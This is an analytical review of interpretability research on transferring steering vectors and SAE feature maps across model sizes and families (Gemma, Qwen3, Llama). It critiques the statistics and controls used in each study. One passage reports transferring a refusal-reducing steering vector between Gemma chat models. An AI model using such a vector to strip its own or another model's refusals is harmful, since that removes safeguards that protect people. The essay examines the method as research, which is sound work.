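Small models are cheaper to study than large ones, so it would be useful if a direction found in a small model also worked in the larger models of its family. Bello and colleagues tested this from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, and Vitenko tested it in *VERS* (2026) from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues also moved a vector, from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B, but they fitted the map on the texts that defined the vector, which the other two studies avoided. Bello and colleagues report that transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors found in the larger model itself, but some of their measurements would look much the same if nothing had transferred. Vitenko used better controls and found that one direction, which makes a model check its work less, kept its effect at every size. A tool that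 describes the small model's hidden states in words worked much worse on the larger models.

### The argument from shared features

The linear representation transferability hypothesis is that, if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a single affine map can connect some layer in one to some layer in the other. For any text of the kind both models were trained on, the map turns the source model's hidden state into approximately the target's. Bello and colleagues deliberately leave "approximately" undefined, but suggest that a stricter version could limit how often the error exceeds a chosen size.

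Their argument starts from a set of features common to all models trained on the same data. Each feature has a vector with $D$ entries, where $D$ is larger than the width of either model. Let the rows of $W$ be these vectors, and let $c(x)$ list how strongly each feature is active on input $x$, with most entries zero. Then $u = W^\top c(x)$ describes the input in a universal space, and each model stores a compressed version of it:

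$$h_A = P_A^\top u + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B^\top u + b_B$$

To get from the source to the target, undo the source's compression with a pseudo-inverse and apply the target's:

$$h_B = M h_A + b, \qquad M = P_B^\top (P_A^\top)^{+}, \qquad b = b_B - M b_A$$

The equation holds exactly only if everything the target stores can be computed linearly from what the source stores, an assumption that Bello and colleagues don't state. Because $D$ is larger than the source's width, the source's compression discards part of $u$, and no pseudo-inverse can recover it. Suppose the universal space has three coordinates, the source stores the first and second, and the target stores the first and third. For $u = (3, 4, 5)$, the source state is $(3, 4)$ and the target state is $(3, 5)$, but $M$ predicts $(3, 0)$. The assumption is stronger when the source is the smaller model, which is the case Bello and colleagues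 care about most.

A fitted map can do better than this $M$. If the third coordinate is usually high when the second is high, regression will use the second to predict the third. But this prediction relies on which features tend to occur together in the anchor texts, so it may fail on texts where they occur separately.

The derivation also assumes that the same features are active with the same strength in both models at the chosen layers. Bello and colleagues say they chose layers at similar relative depths for this reason, but their table of training runs lists layer 20 for both models. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the first and less than halfway through the second. Chen and colleagues matched layer 20 of the smaller model with layer 33 of the larger one. Bello and colleagues suggest predicting each target layer from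 all the source layers at once, which would avoid having to choose which layers to match, but they did not train such a map because of the computation required.

### Comparing two feature dictionaries

To support the idea of shared features, Bello and colleagues compared SAEs for the two Gemma models. The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope*, a public collection by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024). Each SAE has 16,384 features, whose writing directions form the rows of a table with 2,304 columns for the 2B model and 3,584 for the 9B model. Bello and colleagues used least squares to predict the 2B table from the 9B table. The remaining error, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared errors, was about 114. They call this error low and take it as strong evidence that the two sets of features are close to linearly related.

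Two unrelated tables would give almost the same error. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled every writing direction to length 1 after each training update, so the whole 2B table has a norm of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Regression on unrelated predictors still explains some of the variation by luck. The expected share is the number of predictors divided by the number of rows, which here is $3{,}584 / 16{,}384$, or about 22 percent. The error to expect by chance is therefore

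$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113$$

Neither paper includes this calculation, which needs only the sizes of the tables and the lengths of their rows. An error of 114 means that the regression explained about 21 percent of the variation, slightly less than expected by chance. Bello and colleagues also point out that the average error per entry is small, but at about 0.019 it is nearly as large as a typical entry, which is about 0.021.

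They compared their result with random matrices of the same dimensions, which gave much larger errors, but they don't say how they scaled those matrices. With entries from a standard normal distribution, the table to be predicted would have a norm of 6,144 instead of 128, and the expected error would be about 5,430. Random rows of length 1 would give an expected error of about 113. Huang and colleagues' comparison of their maps with a random matrix had the same weakness.

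The chance-level result is not evidence against shared features either, because the comparison paired the rows arbitrarily. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE separately from random weights, so feature 5,000 might respond to dogs in one model and to dates in the other. The regression could succeed only if the features happened to be in the same order in both SAEs. A fair test would be to match features that are active on the same tokens, fit the map on some of the pairs, and check it on the rest.

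### Steering Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B

The steering experiments used a map between hidden states, so they don't depend on the order of the features. Bello and colleagues trained the map for four passes over ten million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, holding out a tenth for validation. For the chat versions of the models, they replaced a third of this text with conversations between people and chatbots. They report validation losses of 5.9 to 6.0 for these maps, but not how much the target model's hidden states vary, so readers can't calculate the held-out $R^2$.

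In the first experiment, Bello and colleagues transferred three features from the 2B model's SAE to the 9B model: writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing French. They transferred each feature with the map between hidden states, and again with a separate map that predicts the 9B model's hidden state directly from SAE feature activations. Steering was more effective with the separate map, which they had expected because it avoids recovering the feature activations from a hidden state.

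That explanation is incomplete, because the SAE computes its activations from the same hidden state and cannot add information to it. A more likely reason is that the second map has 16,384 inputs instead of 2,304. It can fit a separate direction for each feature, based on how the 9B model's states differ when that feature is active in the 2B model. The map between hidden states has only 2,304 columns for all the features, so its direction for dogs is partly tied to its directions for other features. The second map's lower validation loss, 5.4, is consistent with this explanation.

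These results are qualitative, but a random vector would rarely make a model write about dogs, so that result is unlikely to be an accident. The evidence is weaker for less specific behavior. Bello and colleagues ran no random-vector control in any experiment. They also added the map's offset to every steering vector, although it should cancel out, so it may account for part of the steering effect. Steering with the offset alone would have measured its contribution.

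The second experiment took a vector that reduces refusals and transferred it between the chat versions of the models, in both directions. GPT-4.1 rated each response as harmful or harmless. Bello and colleagues report that the transferred vectors had the same effect as native ones over a range of steering strengths. They averaged only 15 responses at each strength, so the standard error of a single rate of harmful responses can be as high as 13 percentage points, and a moderate loss in transfer could go unnoticed. The result is still useful evidence of transfer, because a vector that merely disrupted the model would mostly produce incoherent text, which GPT-4.1 would probably rate harmless.

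### Why the multiple-choice correlations are hard to interpret

In the third experiment, the 9B model answered two-choice questions on 13 topics, such as narcissism, deontology and preferring short-term rewards. Bello and colleagues steered the model with a native vector and with one from the 2B model. In each case, they subtracted the model's raw score (logit) for one answer from its score for the other, then correlated the two sets of differences across questions. The average correlation for each topic was between 0.73 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.88 across topics. They conclude that the transferred vectors were about as effective as the native ones.

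High correlations could also occur without any transfer, because both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions. Suppose the unsteered scores on five questions are $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, and a native vector raises each by 3, to $1, 2, 3, 4, 5$. If the transferred vector has no effect, its scores are the same as the unsteered ones, but their correlation with the native vector's scores is still exactly 1.

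Now let the vectors change different questions by different amounts. If the two vectors' effects are unrelated but equally variable, the correlation between the steered scores is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

where $s$ is the unsteered score and $e$ is the effect of steering. If the effects vary a third as much as the unsteered scores, as measured by standard deviation, the correlation is 0.9. The published correlations are all significantly different from zero, but zero is the wrong baseline.

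The mean squared difference between the two sets of scores is more informative, because it would be 9 in the five-question example. Bello and colleagues report values between 0.005 and 0.096, which correspond to typical score differences of 0.07 to 0.31. Whether these are small depends on how far the native vector moved the scores, which they do not report. If it moved every score by 0.2, a transferred vector with no effect would have a mean squared difference of 0.04, which is within the published range. Subtracting the unsteered scores before comparing the two vectors would show how far each one moved the scores, and a random vector would provide a baseline.

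Bello and colleagues ask at what difference in size linear transfer stops working, for example whether directions found in a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Their models differ in size by roughly a factor of four. Vitenko's largest transfer is from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 235 billion, a factor of about 140.

### A tool that explains hidden states in words

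The direction that Vitenko transferred came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained to turn a hidden state into text and back. The first, the verbalizer, is a copy of Qwen3-1.7B that receives a hidden state in place of one word in its prompt and generates a short explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original hidden state from that explanation. It consists of Qwen3-1.7B's layers up to layer 20, followed by a matrix.

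Vitenko followed a published training method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. First, the verbalizer and reconstructor learned from summaries a larger model had written for about 500,000 positions in web documents. Then they trained together on about 400,000 more positions from web pages and chats, where the verbalizer earned a reward if the reconstructor could rebuild the state from its explanation. This reward does not directly measure whether an explanation is true. In one example, the verbalizer correctly reported that a model had just found a contradiction in its work, but quoted a sentence the model had never written.

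Vitenko scaled the true and rebuilt states to length 1, then measured accuracy as the share of variance explained, like $R^2$. The tool explained 0.632 of the variance on new web and chat text, but only 0.304 on the model's own mathematical reasoning.

To build a steering direction, Vitenko edited the explanations. Qwen3 models reason at length before answering and often stop to check their work, with paragraphs that begin "Wait" or "But". He took one correct solution to a competition problem and recorded the hidden state at 35 paragraph breaks just before such a paragraph. The last part of each explanation $e_i$ predicted what would come next. He replaced it with a fixed passage predicting that the solution would simply continue, which gives the edited explanation $T(e_i)$. The reconstructor $R$ turned both versions into hidden states, and their difference is

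$$\delta_i = R(T(e_i)) - R(e_i)$$

He scaled each difference to length 1, averaged all 35 and scaled the average to length 1. Using the resulting direction $N$ doesn't require the verbalizer or the reconstructor. At each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens of a response, the steered state is

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

so at $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself.

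Steering Qwen3-1.7B along $N$ shortened its responses by 45.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On a large subset of these problems, steering along random directions of the same magnitude left responses as long as before or made them longer. In a separate test on mostly GSM8K problems, steering along the opposite direction, $-N$, nearly doubled the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt, even at a quarter of the strength. A prompt asking for concise solutions shortened GSM8K responses by 34.9 percent with almost no change in accuracy, so steering had only a modest practical advantage over prompting.

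### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko fitted ridge maps from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models with the same tokenizer. He had about 46,700 pairs of hidden states for each map, including those set aside for validation and testing. Bello and colleagues used about 200 times as many tokens, but 46,700 pairs is still about 23 for each of the 1.7B model's 2,048 coordinates. If the pairs were independent and he had used all of them for fitting, the formula given earlier implies that the limited sample would add only about 5 percent to the error of the best possible affine map.

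The anchor texts were web documents and reasoning by both models, sampled at random positions and at paragraph breaks. Vitenko did not select them for doubt, but they are not entirely neutral, because he also built and applied $N$ at paragraph breaks in reasoning. The map therefore had plenty of data about the kind of state that matters for this direction. Using only web pages would have been a harder test.

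He tuned the strength $\alpha$ separately for each larger model on development questions. He considered only strengths that lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point and at most doubled the share of responses that reached the length limit, and chose the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The table shows results on new questions from MATH, a set of harder school-competition problems, and on 128 problems from the AIME, AMC and HMMT competitions.

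| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Tokens saved, MATH (%) | Accuracy change, MATH (points) | Tokens saved, competitions (%) | Accuracy change, competitions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2 | −2.1 | 14.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9 | −0.1 | 11.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2 | −0.6 | 11.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1 | −0.8 | 22.5 | −5.6 |

The savings on MATH are so similar partly because Vitenko chose each model's steering strength to make them match. The more informative result is that a suitable strength existed for each model. The small accuracy losses on MATH may understate the harm from steering, because the larger models solved 98 to 99 percent of these problems without it. They all lost accuracy on the competition problems, which were harder for them. The direction may suppress useful checks along with unnecessary ones, and if so,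 this flaw also transferred to the larger models.

Vitenko's most important control replaced $N$ with random directions from the 1.7B model and sent them through the same maps. This is a better baseline than a random vector drawn in the larger model, because a ridge map shifts any vector toward directions that vary a lot in the anchor texts. The mapped random directions made responses longer, by 6.6 percent in the 8B model, 7.2 percent in the 30B model and 3.5 percent in the 235B model, so the reduction in length with $N$ depended on $N$ itself.

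To compare a transferred direction with a native one, Vitenko computed each model's mean difference between states before ordinary paragraphs and states before paragraphs beginning with "Wait". In the 8B model, its own mean difference saved 26.7 percent of tokens on MATH, and the one transferred from the 1.7B model saved 22.0 percent, about 82 percent as much. The transferred $N$ saved more than either, but $N$ also beat the mean difference within the 1.7B model. Its advantage in the 8B model therefore comes from how Vitenko built it and does not show that transfer improves a direction.

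A version of $N$ from an autoencoder trained on the 8B model would be a closer native comparison, but Vitenko did not build one. As a partial substitute, he mapped the 8B model's own states into the 1.7B model's space, ran the same edits there and mapped the differences back. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the transferred $N$ and saved the same number of tokens on development questions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both directions use the same replacement passage, reconstructor and map back to the 8B model.

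### Why the direction transferred better than the tool

Vitenko also tested whether the 1.7B model's autoencoder could explain the larger models' hidden states. He mapped each state into the 1.7B model's space, used the verbalizer to explain it and the reconstructor to rebuild it, and mapped the result back. For these tests he fitted the maps with 24,000 additional pairs from web and chat text. He tried versions without the explanation and versions that started from the 1.7B model's state on the same text. The table shows how much of the variance in the larger models' states each version explained.

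| How the larger model's state was predicted | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| From its own state, mapped to the 1.7B space and back | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| The same, with an explanation in between | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| From the 1.7B model's state, mapped directly | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| The same, with an explanation in between | 0.318 | 0.374 |

The tool explained 0.334 and 0.386 of the variance, compared with 0.632 on the 1.7B model's own states. The maps and the explanations each lose some of the variance. As a rough check, multiplying 0.632 by the shares of variance that the maps alone preserve gives 0.37 and 0.43. These are slightly more than the tool achieved, so the drop is close to what we would expect from the two losses combined.

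The explanations also contained little that was specific to the larger model. An explanation of the 8B model's own state predicted that state only slightly better than an explanation of the 1.7B model's state on the same text (0.334 compared with 0.318). Most of what the tool recovered was therefore information that both models had taken from the text. In a separate test, Vitenko looked at about 964 paragraph breaks where the two models differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Differences between their explanations correlated only weakly with this gap, at 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model, depending on how he scored the explanations. Mapping the 8B model's state into the 1.7B space and taking its dot product with $N$, without any text, gave a correlation of 0.38. The mapped state therefore held information about the larger model that the explanation lost.

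The results for direct mapping also bear on Bello and colleagues' hypothesis. An affine map from the 1.7B model's states explained 43.7% of the variance in the 8B model's states and 50.0% in the 30B model's. Adding a small nonlinear network raised these figures only to 46.5% and 51.2%. Within this model family, the affine map did nearly as well as the more flexible one, but both failed to capture much of what the larger models represent.

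A steering direction can still work after such losses because only its component along the ideal direction needs to be accurate. Suppose the mapped direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the ideal one. Making it 1.43 times as long restores the full push along the ideal direction but adds an equally large push at right angles to it. The random controls suggest that this extra push would have little effect on response length. A rebuilt hidden state with the same cosine similarity would have a squared error of 60 percent of the true state's squared length, and no change of length could bring it close to the true state. Tuning $\alpha$ for each model can therefore compensate for errors in a transferred direction, but there is no equivalent adjustment for a reading.

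The way Vitenko built $N$ also removes many of the autoencoder's errors. If the reconstructor makes the same mistake on the original and edited explanations, the mistake cancels in the difference, and mistakes that vary among the 35 positions partly average out. This helps even within the 1.7B model, where the autoencoder explains only 0.304 of the variance on reasoning text but still produces a direction that works. Reading a larger model doesn't benefit from this averaging, because each explanation has to be right about a single hidden state.

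Shorter reasoning is also easy to induce, since both $N$ and the simple mean difference achieve it. Vitenko transferred directions only for this behavior, on mathematical problems and within one model family. Directions for rarer concepts may not work after transfer through equally inaccurate maps, as with the Latvian steering vectors in Gemma.

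## One labelled feature dictionary applied to many models

Vitenko's tool generated a new explanation for every hidden state, and it became much less accurate on models it was not trained for. A dictionary of SAE features that already have labels is simpler to share. If a map connects the dictionary to another model, one can look up a concept by its label and find where that model represents it. Puri and colleagues call such a dictionary a Concept Atlas. They took theirs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and aligned it with GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base, the instruction-tuned and one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

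They fitted the maps on ordinary sentences, which avoids the circularity in Huang and colleagues' results. They also mapped between the atlas and models from other families, which Chen and colleagues did not try. With a Procrustes map, a search among 454 Llama neurons nearly always ranked the right one first, and transferred steering vectors kept about 85 percent of the native effect. Neither test used the atlas's labels, which distinguish the atlas from an ordinary map between models.

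### One vector for each sentence

The anchor texts were 500,000 sentences from the Pile, about 30 tokens long on average. Gemma and Llama split a sentence into different tokens, so Puri and colleagues reduced each sentence to one vector per model by taking each coordinate's maximum over the tokens. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 7 and 2, the sentence's value for that feature is 7.

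The Gemma vector has 16,384 entries, one for each SAE feature, and the Llama vector has 14,336, one for each neuron in a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The map therefore runs from labelled features to individual neurons, whereas the maps in earlier sections connected two residual streams.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this pooling discards the order of the tokens. It can also give a sentence that mentions chess once the same value as one that mentions it five times. Each entry in the pooled vector may come from a different token, so the vector is not a state that either model produced. The map learns from these composite vectors, but steering adds the map's output to the states of single tokens.

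Taking the maximum also favors positive values, so if a neuron marks a concept with a large negative activation, the pooled vector barely reflects it. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the atlas's labels, avoided this in its own tests of neurons by using the largest absolute value.

### A chess query from start to finish

Feature 13,419 of the atlas has the label "Chess-related terminology and figures". The simplest query for chess is a vector $q$ with a 1 in position 13,419 and zeros everywhere else. Let $M$ be the map from the atlas to one layer of Llama, with a row $m_k$ for each neuron and a column for each atlas feature. The score of neuron $k$ is the cosine similarity between its row and the query:

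$$s_k = \frac{m_k^\top q}{\lVert m_k \rVert\, \lVert q \rVert}$$

With only one nonzero entry in $q$, this is the chess entry of the neuron's row divided by the length of the row.

Neuron 4,693 had the highest score in layer 3 of the base model. To check what it responds to, Puri and colleagues looked up the test sentence that activated it most, which was a commentary on a game in which White's bishop captures a pawn with check. The same query led to neuron 4,561 in layer 19 of the R1 version, whose top sentence also comes from an annotated game, and to neuron 10,656 in layer 25 of the instruction-tuned model, whose top sentence describes an update to the chess engine Houdini. Finding these neurons did not require labelling any Llama neurons. But one sentence per neuron is weak evidence, and the Houdini sentence is about software and memory sizes as well as chess.

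The list of scores, $s$, also serves as the steering vector. The steered activation is

$$h' = (h + \lambda s)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda s \rVert}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. The fraction restores the original length, so a stronger push replaces more of the original content instead of making the activation longer. For example, adding $9 \times (1, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ gives $(12, 4)$, which the rescaling turns into about $(4.7, 1.6)$. The length is still 5, but the direction is now mostly that of the steering vector.

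Steering with a single atlas feature often made the models repeat similar tokens endlessly, so Puri and colleagues combined several related features by setting more entries of $q$ to 1. Without steering, the instruction-tuned Llama continued a prompt that introduces a joke with one about a scarecrow. With a query built from four features for dogs and cats, it wrote one about a cat who joins a band as a "purr-cussionist". A query built from 14 features for Reddit comments worked less well, producing a joke about comments in which the model kept repeating that it didn't understand the joke.

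A user can also write a query by searching the labels with a text-embedding model and weighting the closest matches, or by running example texts through Gemma and using the average activations of the atlas features. The second method does not use the labels.

### Five ways to fill in the matrix

Puri and colleagues compared five methods for computing $M$ from the same pooled vectors:

- Covariance records how strongly each neuron and each atlas feature vary together.
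- Correlation divides each covariance by the two standard deviations, so features with large activations do not count for more.
- Linear regression predicts the neurons' activations from the atlas features by least squares.
- Semantic Lens, a simplified version of an existing method, takes the sentences that activate a neuron most and averages their atlas vectors.
- Procrustes scales each pooled vector to length 1 and finds the best-fitting matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1.

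They first tested the matrices on ranking sentences. For each of 100 atlas features, they ranked 500,000 new sentences by how strongly each one activated the feature in Gemma. They then translated a query for that feature and ranked the same sentences by how similar Llama's activations were to the translated query. If the map works, the sentences that activate the feature in Gemma should be near the top of Llama's ranking.

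They scored the rankings by AUROC and average precision. AUROC is the chance that a sentence that activates the feature ranks above one that doesn't. Average precision puts more weight on the top of the list, and a random ranking scores 0.046 because only about 4.6 percent of sentences activate a typical feature. The table gives the range of both scores over five layers of the three Llama models. It also includes the retrieval scores discussed below, which come from one layer of the instruction-tuned model.

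| Method | AUROC, ranking texts | Average precision, ranking texts | Mean reciprocal rank, finding neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Linear regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Covariance | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Procrustes | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.36 to 0.49 | 0.97 |

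Procrustes scores only slightly higher than covariance on AUROC but much higher on average precision. Covariance separates the two groups of sentences almost as well overall, but it ranks many more irrelevant sentences near the top of the list, where a person searching for a concept would look. The base and instruction-tuned models have nearly identical scores, and the R1 version scores a little lower at every layer.

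The comparison is unfair to linear regression. Scoring Llama's activations for chess requires a probe, which, as explained earlier, needs a map from the target (Llama) back to the source (the atlas). Puri and colleagues instead used the matrix that predicts Llama's neurons from the atlas. This makes no difference for Procrustes, whose steering and probe rules coincide, but it can make a large difference for regression. The proper baseline would have been to regress the atlas's chess feature on Llama's neurons, since this predicts the quantity the test uses to rank sentences.

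Dividing each row by its length also favors the Procrustes map, whose rows already have length 1, so success in tests scored this way does not show that Procrustes captures more of the relation between Gemma and Llama than regression does.

### Finding one neuron among 454

The retrieval test measures whether a query for a concept finds the neuron that represents it. Puri and colleagues took published descriptions of the neurons in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama and had GPT-4o mini write 20 sentences to fit each description. For each neuron, they ran the sentences through Gemma, averaged the pooled atlas activations to get a query, and ranked Llama's neurons by their scores. The mean reciprocal rank is the retrieval score described earlier, where 1 is perfect.

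Procrustes had the highest reciprocal rank, 0.97, and clearly separated the correct neuron from the rest. When the scores were converted into probabilities that sum to 1 over all candidates, Procrustes gave the correct neuron 0.92 on average. Semantic Lens had the second-highest reciprocal rank, 0.80, but gave the correct neuron only 0.05. A larger atlas with 65,536 features produced almost the same results.

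Finding a neuron in practice is harder than in this test, because the layer has 14,336 neurons and the search covered only 454. A random ordering of the 454 candidates has an expected score of 0.0147, compared with about 0.0007 for the whole layer. Puri and colleagues kept only neurons with reliable descriptions. The neurons they searched for needed reliable descriptions, since a wrong one would make the answer key wrong, but the neurons they removed could have stayed in the search as wrong answers. Someone looking for a chess neuron has to pick it out from thousands of neurons with vague or mixed meanings, which are the most likely to be mistaken for it.

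They also kept only the neurons that their own 20 sentences activated most strongly in Llama, so running those sentences directly through Llama would have found all 454. The test shows that going through Gemma loses very little of this information, which is a meaningful result for a map fitted on unrelated sentences. But there is no evidence here that the atlas finds anything one couldn't find more simply with the same sentences.

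### From 1,000 to 500,000 anchor texts

Puri and colleagues repeated the retrieval test with smaller samples of the anchor texts. An earlier section quoted three of the sample sizes for two of the methods. The full results, as mean reciprocal ranks, are:

| Anchor texts | Linear regression | Covariance | Correlation | Semantic Lens | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
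| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 250,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Procrustes gains little after 50,000 texts, or about 1.5 million tokens. The probability it assigns to the correct neuron also levels off, rising from 0.15 with 1,000 texts to 0.68 with 10,000 and 0.87 with 50,000, but only to 0.92 with more. Covariance and correlation hardly depend on the amount of data, so their low scores are not due to noise. Semantic Lens is still improving slowly at 500,000 texts, perhaps because a larger collection contains better examples of what each neuron responds to.

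Procrustes did well with surprisingly few texts. The atlas has 16,384 dimensions, so 10,000 texts leave the map undetermined along thousands of directions, yet the correct neuron usually ranked first. Ranking 454 candidates evidently does not require the whole map. The test also used concepts that GPT-4o mini could write sentences about, and ordinary text probably covers those better than it covers the average atlas feature.

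Linear regression does as well as Procrustes with 10,000 texts, but its performance collapses with more. In another of the tests, the decline began only beyond 100,000 texts. Puri and colleagues do not explain the decline. The way the rows are scored may be the cause, as suggested earlier, but this remains untested. A test could keep the same regression matrices and rank neurons by predicted activation instead of cosine similarity. Until someone does this, the decline is a reason to be careful with this procedure, but not to conclude that extra anchor texts harm regression maps in general. Chen and colleagues' maps still worked after training on many millions of tokens.

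### Steering by label

To test steering, Puri and colleagues built ten queries from the atlas's labels, for subjects such as gardening, video games, cars and science fiction. Each combines between 4 and 34 features. They let the steered models continue 30 short openings, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. If a share $r_0$ of outputs does so without steering and a share $r_\lambda$ does at strength $\lambda$, the faithfulness of the steering is

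$$\max_\lambda \frac{r_\lambda - r_0}{1 - r_0} \times 100$$

This is the percentage of the possible improvement achieved at the best strength. For instance, a rise from 10 to 55 percent of outputs scores 50.

With Procrustes maps, steering a single layer scored between 24 and 55, and steering several Llama layers at once scored 85. Procrustes maps scored highest in most of these tests, but not at layer 12.

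An earlier version of the paper reported much weaker steering. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Procrustes scored only 5 to 7 in layers 3 to 25 and 31 in layer 30. Puri and colleagues concluded that steering with the atlas works mainly in the final layers, but that conclusion no longer holds given the later results. The earlier version tried strengths of 1, 10 and 50 in both directions, while the later one tried ten strengths between 1 and 100. Because the score counts only the best strength, a coarse set of strengths can miss the useful range. The later version also used more openings and shorter continuations, so the strengths may not account for the whole change.

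The judging was lenient. GPT-4o mini was told to count a literal mention of the concept as enough, and one worked example in its instructions gives full marks for Paris to a text that consists of "Paris, Texas, USA" followed by a list of years. A model that repeats the word "garden" would therefore pass as successfully steered toward gardening. Puri and colleagues report no measure of fluency with the scores, though they saw steering produce endless repetition. Their random-vector baseline does not rule out that such repetition raised the scores, because random vectors can break a model's text but are unlikely to make it repeat the right word. All ten concepts are also subjects that a text can simply mention. Refusal, sycophancy and the other behaviors that Huang and colleagues studied would be harder to fake this way, and harder to steer.

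### How much steering the map loses

A separate experiment compares translated vectors with native ones. GPT-4o mini wrote between 136 and 171 texts for each of the ten concepts. Puri and colleagues computed the mean difference between each concept's texts and all the others, both in the instruction-tuned Llama and in the atlas. They then translated the atlas vector into Llama. The table shows faithfulness.

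| Layer | Native vector | Procrustes | Best of the other four maps | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

On average, the Procrustes vectors score 32.2 and the native ones 37.8, a gap of 5.6 points. The gap is much larger in the layers where native steering works best, 10 points in layer 12 and 14 in layer 19, but layers 3 and 30 bring the average gap down. Someone steering at a single layer would choose one where steering works well, so their loss would be closer to 10 or 14 points than to 5.6.

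This is still the strongest evidence in the paper for the map. Both vectors come from the same texts, the map was not trained on those texts, and the lenient judging applies equally to both vectors. The comparison is also cleaner than Huang and colleagues' transfers between concepts, where the anchor texts had the same two-choice format as the texts that defined the vectors. As with retrieval, however, the queries come from example texts, so the experiment measures the loss from the map but not from the labels.

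### What the labels add and lose

Users read the labels to choose which atlas feature to put into a query. To write the labels, Puri, Jain and colleagues ran about 89 million sentences through Gemma, collected the 1,000 that activated each feature most, and gave a language model a small sample of these with the active words marked. The model described what the marked words had in common.

Such descriptions are often slightly wrong. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". A person who wants sentences about trousers would pick this feature and get sentences about experience instead. To measure how common such problems are, Puri, Jain and colleagues scored a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary on four measures:

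| Measure | What it checks | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written from the label activate the feature | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | Existing texts that fit the label activate it more than others | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Purity | Texts that activate it strongly fit the label | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | Changing its activation makes the model write about the label | 0.17 | 0.15 |

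A clarity of 0.57 means that about 79 percent of the time, a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text does, compared with 50 percent by chance. The larger dictionary has worse labels, probably because its features stand for narrower concepts that are harder to put into words. The two atlases did equally well on the retrieval test, but that test did not use the labels, so its results do not reflect this disadvantage.

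The faithfulness score matters most for steering. It uses the same formula as the steering test above, so 0.17 corresponds to 17 on that scale. It was measured by steering Gemma itself with one feature at a time, so much of the difficulty of steering by label arises before any map is involved. Knowing what activates a feature is not enough to know what the feature does when someone turns it up. Puri, Jain and colleagues also tried labels that list the words a feature makes more likely, which scored 0.29, compared with 0.21 for ordinary labels in the same comparison. Labels of that kind might work better in an atlas meant for steering, although they scored worse on clarity and responsiveness.

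The study also used GPT-4o mini at nearly every stage, to judge the labels, write the texts for the retrieval and native comparisons, and rate the steered outputs. If it makes the same error about a concept each time, the results will look more consistent than they should.

### What an atlas saves

Puri and colleagues estimate the saving over interpreting each model separately at one to two orders of magnitude, but they did not measure it. Published figures make the estimate plausible. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE with 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens, and each SAE with 65,536 features on 8 billion. The 500,000 anchor sentences contain about 15 million tokens, so the new model has to process roughly 270 times less text than it would for training one of the smaller SAEs. According to the retrieval results, 50,000 sentences would work nearly as well, which would reduce the text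 by another factor of ten.

Labelling the smaller dictionary of Puri, Jain and colleagues cost roughly 560 dollars for one layer of one model. Finding the most activating sentences took 524 GPU-hours, at an assumed price of 1 dollar an hour, and the language model that wrote the labels cost about 2 dollars per 1,000 features. These costs add up for someone who wants labels for every layer of many models. An atlas avoids most of them because a single pass over the anchor texts supplies the activations of all layers at once.

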